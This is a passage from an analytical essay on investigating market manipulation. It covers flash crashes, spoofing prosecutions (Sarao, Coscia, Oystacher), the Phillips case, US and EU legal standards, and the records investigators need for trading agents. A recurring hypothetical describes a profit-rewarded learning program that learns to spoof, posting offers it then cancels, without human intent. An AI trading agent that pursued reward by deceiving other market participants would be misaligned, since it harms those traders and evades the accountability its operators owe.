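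The first inquiry could miss Sarao partly because of the records it used. The staff based part of their account on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, which used completed trades. When spoofing works, nobody trades against the spoofer's large orders, so data on trades alone omits those cancelled orders and, with them, most of the evidence. The staff also summarised the order book, but Aldrich and colleagues write that those summaries did not accurately show the imbalances that the authorities later accused Sarao of creating.

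The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes how Sarao worked. One of his programs, which he switched on and off with a mouse click, typically placed five sell orders at different prices above the best offer. When the best offer moved, the program moved all five with it, usually within half a second, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. He switched it on about 3,650 times from 2009 to 2014. Another program added one contract to an order whenever someone else joined the queue at the same price, which sent Sarao's order to the back, where it was also unlikely to trade. He also placed orders by hand, some for 2,000 contracts, the largest size the exchange allowed.

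Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. He admitted that he meant the orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, and that he made at least $12.9 million from them. He also admitted using the layering program about 14 times on the day of the crash, when its orders averaged over 20% of the sell side of the book while it was running. But the spoofing charge concerned a different day, 10 March 2014.

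Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), a Reuters report, describes the plea as covering charges that the trader contributed to the crash. In the plea agreement, he admitted placing fraudulent orders on 6 May, but the facts he admitted don't mention the crash. The agreement lists only enough facts to support the plea, so the omission is not a denial that he contributed.

In a parallel civil settlement, described in the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*, Sarao admitted the allegations in the CFTC's complaint. This admission matters more for the link to the crash, but it is still poor evidence of what caused the crash. It deserves a lot of weight as evidence of what he intended when he placed his orders, but he had no special knowledge of why thousands of other people and programs sold.

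### Whether Sarao caused the crash

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like Sarao's usually move the price. On 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they compared each five-second price change with the state of the order book just before it:

r(t) = β₀ + β₁ d(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here r is the price change, d is the number of contracts on offer minus the number bid for, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much the price moves after an imbalance. Sarao's program typically added 2,400 contracts in total between the fourth and seventh price levels of the book. Adding that many contracts lowered the price by an estimated 0.0135 basis points at most, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash.

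Sarao's orders could stay in the book for much longer than five seconds, but even if the five-second effect recurred in every interval for a full hour, it would add up to only about ten basis points. When Aldrich and colleagues excluded 6 May, the day of the crash, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They note that one would see this if Sarao's program happened to be running on a day when something else pushed the price down.

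The order book also looked similarly lopsided on some days without a crash. According to the plea agreement, Sarao used the layering program on 27 April, 4 May and 5 May as well, so his orders did not usually produce a flash crash.

This is consistent with his admission that the spoofing worked, because someone can profit from spoofing thousands of times without being able to bring down a market. He made about $9.7 million with the layering program, or roughly $2,650 each time he switched it on. The smallest possible move in the E-mini price was worth $12.50 per contract, so he could have earned $2,650 by getting a price one step better on about 210 contracts. One step was about 2.5 basis points, which is larger than Aldrich and colleagues' average effect but tiny compared with the crash.

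The government's experts disagreed, finding that large imbalances deep in the order book had significant effects on later prices. Averages from ordinary days are also an unreliable guide to an extraordinary one, because an order that has no effect in a calm market might destabilize a fragile one. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. If some programs monitored the deeper levels of the book and withdrew from the market in response to the orders there, Sarao's orders could have helped to remove the buyers. The evidence makes it unlikely that he caused the crash, but it does much less to establish whether he made a fragile market slightly more fragile.

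Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. That is a separate point about blame, and it holds up better than the claim about cause. It does not change his guilt for spoofing.

### Replaying the market without one trader

Replaying the market without a trader's orders can test that trader's influence, but for spoofing the replay has to predict how other traders would have responded to the different order book. Spoofing does its harm by changing what other traders do. If nobody traded against Sarao's layered orders, removing them and leaving everything else unchanged would produce the same trades at the same prices. That test would make any spoofer whose orders went unfilled look harmless.

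Nobody could do this properly for 2010 because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, analysts did not have the specifications of the algorithms active that day. Aldrich and colleagues built a simple simulation instead. In it, ordinary traders place orders more or less at random, while two fast traders watch for the price to fall by two steps in a row. When it does, one of them sells into all the best bids and then posts new orders one step lower, which can trigger the other fast trader. A run counted as a crash if the price moved 5% within about a minute. They ran the simulation 100 times under each set of conditions, with and without extra selling pressure to represent the fund company.

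| Ordinary traders' share of turns in the market | Runs with a crash, no large seller | Runs with a crash, large seller present |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

The large seller makes a crash more likely in each case shown, but a shortage of ordinary traders makes a much bigger difference. The large order is nearly harmless when there are many ordinary traders, and when there are few, the market usually crashes even without it. If the real market was anything like this, an inquiry that examines only the trigger misses the more important factor.

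The simulation cannot settle Sarao's role, however. Its fast traders react only to price changes and not to the rest of the order book, so a spoofer could not influence them through the book. Aldrich and colleagues also warn that the fast traders' rule is stylised and does not accurately describe real firms. The simulation is good evidence that a crash can happen without a manipulator, but weak evidence that this one did.

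### The Treasury market in 2014 and crypto in 2025

On 15 October 2014, the market for US government debt had a similar swing, except that prices shot up before falling back. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points that day but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level. The sharpest moves came within about twelve minutes, and no policy announcement explained them.

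Five public bodies investigated together, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury notes that they had non-public data from both the bond and futures markets. Their analysis still "did not reveal a clear, single cause", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. Treasury & Risk (2015) reports that they did find that banks practically stopped making offers for six minutes, and that high-frequency trading firms were often on both sides of the same trade, which may have amplified the price move.

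When one firm is both buyer and seller, the trade can look like wash trading, a form of manipulation in which someone trades with themselves to create a false impression of activity. But a firm that runs several programs independently can trade with itself by accident, when one program buys what another is selling. Investigators can use records that identify the accounts to establish that both sides belonged to one firm, but not whether anyone at the firm intended the trade.

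The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 was harder to reconstruct because the trading was spread across many exchanges. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) attributes its start to a threat of 100% US tariffs on China. Many traders had borrowed to make larger bets. Someone who puts up $10,000 and borrows $90,000 to hold bitcoin loses the whole $10,000 if the price falls 10%, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin before that happens, which is called liquidation. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger more liquidations. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in roughly a day. Crypto markets lacked the automatic trading halts that stock exchanges have.

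The trigger is fairly clear and the amplifier is well understood, but much is still open to argument. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, in the law-firm publication SKrypto, lists a deliberate attack, a systemic failure, excessive borrowing and unregulated market makers as possible explanations. According to CoinGecko, a crypto data company, Star Xu, the head of the exchange OKX, blamed marketing campaigns by its competitor Binance. ForkLog reports that Kris Marszalek, the head of the exchange Crypto.com, asked regulators to examine the exchanges with the most liquidations and check whether they had slowed down or mispriced trades. Those are sensible questions, but Xu and Marszalek both had a commercial interest in the answers.

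Even the size of the event is uncertain. According to Independent Reserve, an Australian exchange, a co-founder of the trading platform Hyperliquid suggested that some of its centralised rivals had understated their liquidations by as much as a factor of 100. CoinGecko says about 70% of the liquidations happened within 40 minutes, but values them at $6.93 billion, only about 36% of $19 billion. Until someone obtains complete order records from the exchanges and reconciles them, there is little point in asking whether a particular trader, human or automated, attacked the market.

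### Records an investigator needs

An inquiry must first secure records of every order, change, cancellation and trade, with accurate times. Accurate times matter most when an event crosses from one market to another. On 6 May 2010, the Nasdaq stock exchange's order book in New Jersey responded to price changes in Chicago after seven or eight milliseconds. If one exchange's clock had been ten milliseconds out, the response could have seemed to come before its cause. The trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used gave times only to the nearest second, with a sequence number to sort the trades within each second. That was enough to study how traders' holdings changed, but not to work out which program had reacted to which.

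Next, the investigator has to connect each order to an account and each account to whoever controlled it. CME Group told the Senate that more than 9,000 user IDs were active in the E-mini during the hour of the crash. Each ID does not necessarily represent one person or program, since a firm may run several programs through one account or one program through several accounts. If the investigator misses that two accounts had the same controller, a spoofer's small genuine order and large false order can look like the work of two unrelated traders.

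The code and settings of a program that follows fixed rules explain most of what it did. For example, anyone who has the 9% rule and the volume figures can calculate roughly how much the program tried to sell in each minute. A learning agent's code may contain only the method of learning, so the investigator also needs the exact version of the trained model that was running, the reward it was trained on, and a log of what it observed before each action. If the agent was still experimenting, the log should also show which actions it chose at random, because a random order is a poor guide to what the agent had learned.

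An agent that keeps learning can overwrite this evidence. In the earlier corn example, a table saved a month later would show that the program assigned the misleading bid a high value, but not when that value first exceeded the value of an honest sale. Establishing that would require copies saved along the way. The dates matter because they show whether the firm's staff could have noticed the tendency before the day in question.

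With a working copy of the agent, an investigator can run experiments that were impossible after the 2010 crash. For example, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade heavily to see whether the other would retaliate, which helps distinguish coordination from bad learning. That distinction is much harder to make from order records alone. An investigator could also remove a suspected spoofer's orders from the recorded book, run a preserved agent on the altered book and see whether it still sells. This would supply part of what Aldrich and colleagues lacked, but a full replay would also need copies of the other important agents, and investigators would still have to guess how human traders would have reacted.

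An investigator needs somewhat different records for language-model agents. The same request can produce different answers, so the investigator would want the full prompt, any news or data the model retrieved, the orders it sent and the settings that control how random its answers are. The model's supplier may also replace it with a newer version, after which nobody outside that company can rerun the prompt on the original model. These records are likely to be scattered among the designer, the deployer and the user. If any of them deletes its part, the investigator may still be able to show which account moved the price, but can no longer show why its agent placed the order.

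## Matching the pattern to a legal prohibition

Once investigators know which account placed which orders, they have to find a rule that those orders break. Some rules depend on what a person intended and others on how the orders affected the market, so the same orders can be lawful in Chicago but unlawful in Paris.

Here is a pattern to try against each rule. A firm trains a program to trade corn futures, with profit as its only reward. The program learns to post offers to sell 200 contracts near the best price, buy a few contracts when the price dips, and cancel the offers within half a second. It does this hundreds of times in a month. Nobody at the firm asked for this or noticed it, and the firm ran ordinary tests before switching the program on. This example assumes for now that only people can have intent.

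The main US statute on futures is the Commodity Exchange Act, and the CFTC's rules add to it. The Securities Exchange Act covers shares.

| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind needed | Result for the corn program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(A) | Buying above the lowest offer or selling below the highest bid | None | No breach |
| Section 4c(a)(5)(B) | Disorderly trading around the close | Intent or recklessness | No breach unless someone was reckless |
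| Section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Spoofing | Intent to cancel the order | No breach |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Manipulative or deceptive schemes | Intent or recklessness (disputed for genuine trades) | No breach unless someone was reckless |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Manipulating a price | Specific intent to cause an artificial price | No breach |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), if the program traded shares | Manipulative or deceptive schemes | Intent for genuine trades; recklessness may be enough for deception | No breach |
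| Section 9(a)(2) of the same Act | A series of trades that moves a share's price or makes it look actively traded | The purpose of getting others to trade | No breach |
| CME Group's Rule 575 | Disruptive orders and messages | Intent or recklessness, depending on the paragraph | Possible breach if the firm's controls were poor |
| Market Abuse Regulation (EU and UK), Article 12(1)(a), if the program traded there | Giving a false signal or securing an artificial price, or being likely to | None in the definition | Probable breach |

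### The disruptive practices in US futures law

Congress added section 4c(a)(5) in 2010. Its ban on violating bids and offers imposes strict liability, which does not depend on intent or carelessness. A trader violates an offer by paying $3.10 for corn while somebody else is offering it at $3.07. Industry groups asked the CFTC to require intent for this ban as well. The CFTC refused in its 2013 guidance because Congress had written a state-of-mind requirement into the bans on spoofing and on disorderly trading at the close, but not into this one. But it said it would not pursue someone over a single, purely accidental trade.

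This ban rarely applies to agents, though its strict liability would be useful when nobody can find any intent behind an agent's orders. The CFTC applies the ban only where software doesn't automatically match orders at the best price. On an electronic exchange, the corn program couldn't violate the $3.07 offer, because the exchange would fill its order at $3.07.

The ban on disorderly trading covers the closing period, when the exchange sets a contract's settlement price. Unfilled orders can break it because they may still mislead other traders. Conduct just before the closing period can also break it, such as building up a large position to disrupt trading during that period. If someone at the corn firm was reckless, the program's orders could break this rule near the close, but the same orders at eleven in the morning probably would not.

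Spoofing requires an intent to cancel that goes "beyond recklessness", but no other intent. Some commenters on the draft guidance wanted the CFTC to have to prove that a spoofer also meant to mislead other traders and profit from it. The CFTC declined, saying Congress had put no such requirement in the statute. Someone who posts an offer only to check that a connection works, planning to withdraw it a second later, therefore has the required intent without wishing to mislead anyone. Such test orders seem to fit the statute's definition of spoofing, and CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026), a notice to traders on its exchanges, prohibits them in real products.

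Nobody at the corn firm had even this limited intent when the program placed its offers. If someone there had known about the offers, the legal outcome would be less clear. *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets*, a legal article by Kluchenek and Kahn written shortly before the final guidance, cites an estimate that high-frequency traders cancel at least 90% of their orders. These traders know when they place an order that they will probably cancel it. Kluchenek and Kahn argue that this knowledge is not the same as intent to cancel, though it "could come close".

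The distinction makes sense for an honest fast trader, because that trader would be happy to have any of the orders filled. It is harder to apply to the head of trading described earlier, who saw the pattern in the logs every evening and left the program running. Knowledge is certainly more than recklessness, but the statute requires "intent", and the guidance does not settle whether knowledge is enough.

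The guidance appears to still be in effect. CME Group still relied on it in July 2026, and the CFTC still enforces the ban on spoofing. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that in May 2026 the agency settled allegations that a trader had spoofed Treasury futures about 50 times in 2019. But the guidance is only the agency's interpretation of the statute, and a court could interpret the statute differently.

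CME Group's Rule 575 is a bigger danger to the corn firm than any of these provisions. One paragraph covers orders placed at any time of day with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading. An accidental order does not violate the rule. But CME Group expects firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and limit errors and "system anomalies", and it warns that failing to do so may violate Rule 575 or its rule on supervision. Investigators may also compare the firm's testing and monitoring with the best practice in the industry.

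An investigator could therefore build a case on what the firm failed to check, which is much easier to prove than what somebody intended. The firm might reply that there was no anomaly, because the program did exactly what its reward encouraged. That defence would be risky, since the investigator could then ask why the firm never checked what the reward encouraged. Still, Rule 575 is an exchange's rule for its traders, and breaking it is not in itself a crime.

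### Whether manipulation can be reckless

The CFTC has two general rules on manipulation. Rule 180.2 preserves an older prohibition. To enforce it, the agency must prove that the trader could influence prices, that an artificial price existed, that the trader caused it, and that the trader specifically intended to cause it. *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (Beville and Rahill, 2025) points out how hard this is when the effect on the price is brief or other market activity obscures it. Both would be true of the corn program's effect. Even with complete order records, economists could barely detect an effect of Navinder Sarao's far larger orders on ordinary days.

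Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011, does not require an artificial price. It prohibits "intentionally or recklessly" using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud. The CFTC reads those words literally, so a firm could be liable for manipulation that nobody there intended.

Three defence lawyers, Yeres, Houck and Stuart (2019), argue in *A Bridge Too Far* that the CFTC exceeded its powers. When Congress wrote the statute behind Rule 180.1, it borrowed the phrase "manipulative or deceptive device" from section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which courts had already spent decades interpreting. Courts had sometimes accepted recklessness in cases about false statements, but in cases about genuine trades on an open market the leading appeals courts had required specific intent, meaning that the trader's purpose was to distort the price. Yeres and colleagues conclude that Congress borrowed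 this distinction along with the phrase, and that the CFTC had no authority to drop it.

Critics of a recklessness standard also quote the CFTC's own 1982 warning that weakening the intent standard would "wreak havoc with the marketplace". Someone who buys 25 contracts from a thin order book knows that the purchase will push the price up. If disregarding that risk were reckless manipulation, practically every large trader would be a manipulator.

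A trial court in Chicago nevertheless accepted recklessness in 2015, in a case about open-market trading by the food company Kraft. Yeres and colleagues object that the court relied on precedents about false statements and omissions. That is a fair criticism, and one trial court's ruling doesn't bind others.

But their argument is about genuine trades, and the corn program's offers probably don't count as genuine, because the program had learned to remove them before anyone could trade against them. Such an order is more like a false statement than a large purchase, so the CFTC could argue that it belongs with the deception cases, where recklessness may be enough. The obvious reply is that Congress dealt with such orders specifically in the ban on spoofing, and required intent. It would be odd if the CFTC could avoid that requirement by charging the same orders under a more general rule.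 The agency does sometimes use both provisions in one case. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025) describes one such complaint, which the agency dropped in December 2025.

None of this affects the corn firm as described, because its staff had no warning and were not reckless. It would matter a lot to a firm that had seen the pattern in testing.

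### Lawful trades with an unlawful purpose

*United States v. Phillips* (2025), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, is the clearest recent example of how much can depend on purpose. In October 2017 Neil Phillips, who helped run a British hedge fund, bought an option for about $2 million. It would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any time before early January. The dollar was then worth about 14 rand. By 18 December it had fallen to 12.52, but then it rose again.

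In the early hours of 26 December, with the American and European markets shut, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars for rand at whatever price buyers would pay, and to keep going until the rate fell below 12.50. The banker sold $725 million in less than an hour. When the rate touched 12.499, Phillips told the banker to stop.

These trades were all real, and selling dollars for rand is not in itself illegal. A jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud because of his reason for selling. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction, observing that intent is sometimes "the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation".

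Phillips's lawyers said he had also bought the rand as an investment, to keep benefiting from the currency's rise after the option paid out. They wanted the jury to convict only if deception was his sole purpose. The appeals court instead approved the trial judge's test, under which an intent to deceive makes trades manipulative unless the trader would have made the same trades, at the same time and in the same amounts, without it. The court also held that under Rule 180.1 prosecutors did not have to prove that Phillips had created an artificial exchange rate.

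The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal of this decision in June 2026. Such a refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so Lambert (2026) goes too far in *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* by writing that the Court "fully backed" the decision. Phillips's lawyers also didn't ask the Court about the intent test. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fisher, Hecker and colleagues (2026) asked whether the Commodity Exchange Act covers trades in an exempt currency market, and whether it covers a deal made abroad. The decision does not settle the dispute over recklessness either, because the prosecutors set out to prove intent and succeeded.

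Suppose a learning program had held the same option and been rewarded according to the value of its portfolio. Each sale of dollars costs a little, and the one that takes the rate below 12.50 brings in $20 million. With enough practice in a simulator, the program could learn to make exactly the trades Phillips made. The test from his trial would then clear everyone involved, because the trades would have happened without anyone intending to deceive. This would be true even if the firm's staff knew the program was moving the exchange rate, since the judge told the jury that such knowledge was not enough.

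The answer would be much the same for a program that traded shares. Section 10(b) is worded nearly identically to the futures statute, which the Second Circuit used securities cases to interpret. Section 9(a)(2) also requires a purpose, namely to induce others to buy or sell. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), the lawyer Joe Hall argues that the law of manipulation has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents threaten this assumption. That seems right for American law, but European legislators chose a definition that does not depend on such intent.

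### The European definition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, is still in force, and the UK has kept its own version. Article 12(1)(a) defines market manipulation without reference to state of mind. It covers any trade, order or other conduct that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that secures, or is likely to secure, an abnormal or artificial price.

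The corn program probably meets this standard. Each time it posted an offer, other traders saw 200 more contracts for sale that were not available in practice. The regulator would not have to find a trader who was actually fooled, because a likely effect is enough.

However, whether a signal is false can depend on the reason for the order. An honest offer to sell 200 contracts also makes the price dip, but its signal is true because somebody does want to sell them. Fabre and Challet estimated that many large orders can move the price, so a rule against every order that does so would be very broad. With a human trader, the natural way to tell a false order from a true one is to ask what the trader meant to do, which makes intent relevant again.

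An investigator can also examine how a program trades. If, over several hundred episodes, its large offers never trade, it withdraws them whenever a buyer comes close, and it cancels them as soon as its own small bid has been filled, then the offers were false in every sense that mattered to other traders, whatever anybody at the firm was thinking. If a copy of the program has been preserved, the investigator could also simulate an approaching buyer and see how the program responds.

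The trader has a defence under Article 13 of the regulation, *Accepted market practices*, if it establishes legitimate reasons for its conduct and shows that the conduct conforms with a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted. The corn firm might call profit a legitimate reason, but it is hard to imagine a regulator accepting the practice of posting offers that are never available. Even an honest firm with an excellent reason for an unusual trade cannot use this defence if no regulator has accepted the practice, so it would do better to argue that its orders gave no false signal.

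Criminal punishment is different, even in Europe, where a separate EU directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. In the United States, violating the Commodity Exchange Act or Rule 180.1 is a felony only if the violation is wilful. The judge in Phillips's trial told the jury that Phillips had to be aware that his conduct was unlawful.

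One reason for this is that people should have fair warning that an act could send them to prison, and the Second Circuit noted that requiring proof of a guilty state of mind helps to ensure they do. The other reason is that a prison sentence expresses blame, which is hard to justify if a person neither wanted nor foresaw the harm. A European regulator could therefore treat the corn program's trading as manipulation even though nobody at the firm had committed a crime.

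### The worry about honest market-making

The best argument for a definition like Europe's is that intent makes no difference to the victims. A farmer who sells corn too cheaply because of a false offer loses the same amount whether a person planned the tactic or a program arrived at it by chance. A definition based on effects is also easier to apply, since most of the evidence is in the order records.

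It also removes a bad incentive. Under a rule that requires intent, a firm that studies its program and finds the pattern has created evidence against itself, while a firm that never looks can truthfully say it didn't know. Prohibiting reckless conduct as well partly fixes this, and CME Group warns that ignorance is no defence to such conduct. But ordinary carelessness about testing falls short of recklessness, and it may well be the most common reason such programs reach the market.

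The objection is that honest traders also cancel most of their orders and can leave very similar records. In the consultation on the spoofing rule, the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, warned that without a requirement of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited ones. If market makers faced penalties whenever a cancelled order misled someone, they would presumably post fewer orders at worse prices, and everyone else would pay more to trade.

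This worry is serious for any single episode but less convincing for a pattern that recurs hundreds of times. A market maker's cancellations should mostly follow news and price changes, and some of its large orders should trade, whereas the corn program cancels orders after its own purchases, and its large orders never trade.

The difficult cases lie in between. CME Group accepts that traders may place orders at many price levels to get an early place in the queue and later cancel those they no longer want, provided that nothing else suggests a misleading purpose. A learning program might combine this practice with some of the corn program's, so that its large orders trade 3% of the time and no one could tell for certain, from the order records or from its designers, what the orders were for. A definition based on effects would give a regulator more freedom to act against such a program,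 but the regulator would sometimes act against a legitimate one by mistake.

Even the European definition refers to a person who places an order or makes a trade. When an agent places the order, the regulator can establish manipulation without finding anyone who intended it, but it must still decide which person counts as having placed the order.

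## Looking for a person's intent in the orders and the code

Traders rarely confess that they meant to cancel an order when they placed it, so investigators infer this intent from the orders, the software and what people said to each other. Investigators had all three in Michael Coscia's case, so we can see how much each contributed.

### Coscia's two programs

For about ten weeks from August 2011, Coscia ran two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, that Jeremiah Park had written for him. Ripple describes one round of their trading in copper futures, where prices appear as five-digit numbers and the smallest price change is five.

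The software offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. It then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These looked like rising demand, and somebody bought the five contracts at 32755. Next it bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed large offers totaling 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. Somebody sold it five contracts at 32750, and it cancelled the large offers. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second.

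Coscia had gained one price step on five contracts. A step in copper is worth $12.50 per contract, so the round earned $62.50 before fees. At that rate, it would take about 22,400 rounds to make his total profit of $1.4 million. The programs ran the scheme tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders.

In November 2015 a jury convicted Coscia of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that he was the first trader convicted under the 2010 ban on spoofing. He and his firm had already settled with regulators and CME Group for about $4.5 million. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the conviction in August 2017.

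Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could trade against them, and thousands of trades did result. On appeal he added that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs.

### Why two cancellation rates mattered more than one

Coscia was right that a high cancellation rate proves little, since honest market makers have one too. His own figures from Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) illustrate the problem. The jury heard about his trading there, although prosecutors charged him only over his trading on CME Group's Chicago exchange.

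| Coscia's orders on ICE | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | 24,814 | 6,782 |
| Share that traded | 0.5% | about 52% |
| Number that traded | about 124 | about 3,527 |

Overall, about 3,651 of his 31,596 orders traded, or 11.6%. The other 88% or so did not, a lower share than the 98% he attributed to fast traders in general. An investigator who ranked traders only by their overall cancellation rate might have missed him.

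The evidence against Coscia was that his small orders were about 100 times as likely to trade as his large ones. On the Chicago exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded and 0.08% of his large ones did, a ratio of about 445. ICE's compliance director testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate, and that Coscia was the only trader they examined who had two.

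Ordinary reasons for cancelling, such as news or a price change, should affect large and small orders alike. If both sizes on ICE had been equally likely to trade, about 2,870 large orders would have traded instead of 124. A cautious trader might keep large orders further from the market price, which could be an innocent explanation for some of that gap, but Coscia's large orders moved step by step towards the price of his small ones.

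Prosecutors also used the order-to-fill ratio, the average size of the orders a trader shows divided by the average size of the orders that get filled. Suppose someone posts equal numbers of 5-contract and 50-contract orders, and only the small ones get filled. The average order is 27.5 contracts and the average fill is five, so the ratio is 550%. If both sizes got filled equally often, the ratio would be 100%. Coscia's ratio was about 1,600%, while other traders' ranged from 91% to 264%.

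Cleary Gottlieb asks whether a ratio of 500% would also be suspicious and points out that the court gave no answer. The court probably shouldn't give one, because the ratio is a good way to choose whom to investigate but a poor way to decide who is guilty. For example, a trader who keeps large bids well below the market in case of a crash could have a very high ratio without misleading anybody.

### What the code added

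Park described three rules for cancelling the large orders. The time limit is not suspicious by itself, because many legitimate orders expire quickly. The partial-fill rule, which withdrew a large order once part of it had traded, is much harder to explain, because someone who wants to sell 50 contracts and has sold three would normally still want to sell the other 47.

A partial fill can be a sign that a better-informed trader is buying, so a market maker might call it prudent to withdraw the rest of the order. But that danger applies to small orders too, and Coscia's small orders had no such rule. When the CFTC asked him about this before the trial, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

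The code also helped establish when Coscia formed his intent. A person who cancels an order can say that they changed their plan because the market changed, but Coscia had set the cancellation rules before his programs placed any orders. Ripple distinguished on this basis between orders that a trader cancels because of a later event and orders that the trader never wanted filled.

That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a time limit and a partial fill are also later events. Cleary Gottlieb adds that many acceptable programs are designed to avoid trading in some circumstances. In Coscia's case, the evidence of the program's purpose came from Park, the programmer. Park testified that Coscia had asked for a "decoy" to "pump" the market, which Park understood as a wish to make other algorithms react. Ripple accepted that no single piece of this evidence had to prove spoofing, as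 long as a jury could reasonably infer intent from all of it together.

### A trader who left no code

Igor Oystacher traded by hand, so investigators had no cancellation rules to read or programmer to question. In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, Judge St. Eve (2016) describes a mouse whose left button placed larger orders and whose right button placed smaller ones. The CFTC accused him of building up large visible orders on one side of the book and then "flipping". He would place an order in the opposite direction at the same price or better, and a software feature meant to stop traders from trading with themselves would cancel the large orders. Both happened within five milliseconds, so traders who had joined his side of the book had no time to leave, and his new order traded with theirs.

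Oystacher said he was reacting to changing market conditions. The CFTC's expert, the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder, devised a test of this claim. If surprises had made Oystacher change his mind, his orders before each flip should give no sign of it. If the large orders were bait, they should build up just before each flip.

Five seconds before a flip in crude oil futures, Oystacher was adding an average of about 17 contracts per second to the side he was about to cancel. In the last second he added about 74. Over those seconds he also almost stopped using "iceberg" orders, which display only part of their quantity, on that side. They fell from 56% of his orders there to about 2%. On the side where he then traded, 94% of his orders were icebergs. About 69% of the contracts on that side traded, compared with 4% on the side he cancelled. Bessembinder found similar patterns in other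 markets.

The defence's expert, Daniel Fischel, objected that Bessembinder had dismissed the connection between flips and volatility. The objection is sensible, since a volatile market could make someone both trade faster and change direction more often. Volatility might well explain the burst of orders in the last second, but it doesn't explain why Oystacher would choose that second to display almost everything he had.

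Fischel also argued that averages cannot establish what happened in an individual trade. Bessembinder agreed, and claimed only to have found a pattern on the 62 days he studied. The CFTC had picked most of those days because other traders had complained. But the CFTC's complaint listed more than 5,000 particular orders. The pattern makes it likely that most of them were spoofs, but it doesn't prove that any particular order was. This was less of a weakness in Coscia's case, because the same rules governed all his large orders.

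### Carrying on after a warning

Oystacher had also received many warnings. CME Group questioned him about his rapid changes of direction in March 2011. On 24 June 2014 the German futures exchange Eurex fined him and his firm, 3Red, €90,000. Its surveillance staff flagged him for the same behaviour on 25 and 30 July, and Eurex fined him and 3Red €250,000. After further violations in January 2015, it suspended them for 30 days, the longest it could impose.

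After June 2014, Oystacher could no longer claim not to know how his orders looked to others, but he maintained that Eurex was wrong and appealed against all three decisions. Continuing after a warning is strong evidence of what someone knew but weaker evidence of what they wanted, because an honest trader who believes a regulator has misunderstood a legitimate strategy might also carry on. Repetition makes this explanation less believable. Eurex's disciplinary committee accepted that any trader can misjudge the market, but not that Oystacher had misjudged it as often as he cancelled orders.

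St. Eve found Bessembinder's results persuasive and the ignored warnings troubling. She still refused to bar Oystacher from trading before the trial, partly because 3Red had installed controls that capped the size of his visible orders and made him wait a second between cancelling and trading the other way. The case then settled, so no jury weighed the statistics. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016), he and 3Red had to pay $2.5 million, and the court's order found that he had never intended to fill the orders. An independent monitor was also to watch their futures trading for three years, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

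### Jane Street and the arbitrage defence

Investigators can measure cancelled orders. When a firm's trades are all genuine, the dispute is over why it made them, as it was in the case about Neil Phillips's trades in the rand.

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that SEBI alleged unlawful gains of about ₹48 billion from a two-part strategy. SEBI said the firm bought bank shares and futures early in the day, which pushed the index up, while building a larger options position that would profit from a fall, and later sold the shares and futures. Jane Street has described its trading as index arbitrage. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports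 that the firm denied the accusation before the tribunal hearing its appeal.

Arbitrage means profiting from a difference between two prices for effectively the same thing. If the shares in an index cost ₹100 and option prices imply a value of ₹101 for the index, a trader can buy the shares, sell the index through options and keep ₹1 whether prices then rise or fall. So an honest arbitrageur also buys shares while taking an options position that gains when the index falls.

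The relative size of the two positions is a clue to intent. In arbitrage they should roughly match, or the trader is exposed to movements in the index. Someone who pushes up the index to profit from options would want a much bigger options position. A mismatch isn't conclusive, because a firm can combine arbitrage with a separate, honest bet that prices will fall.

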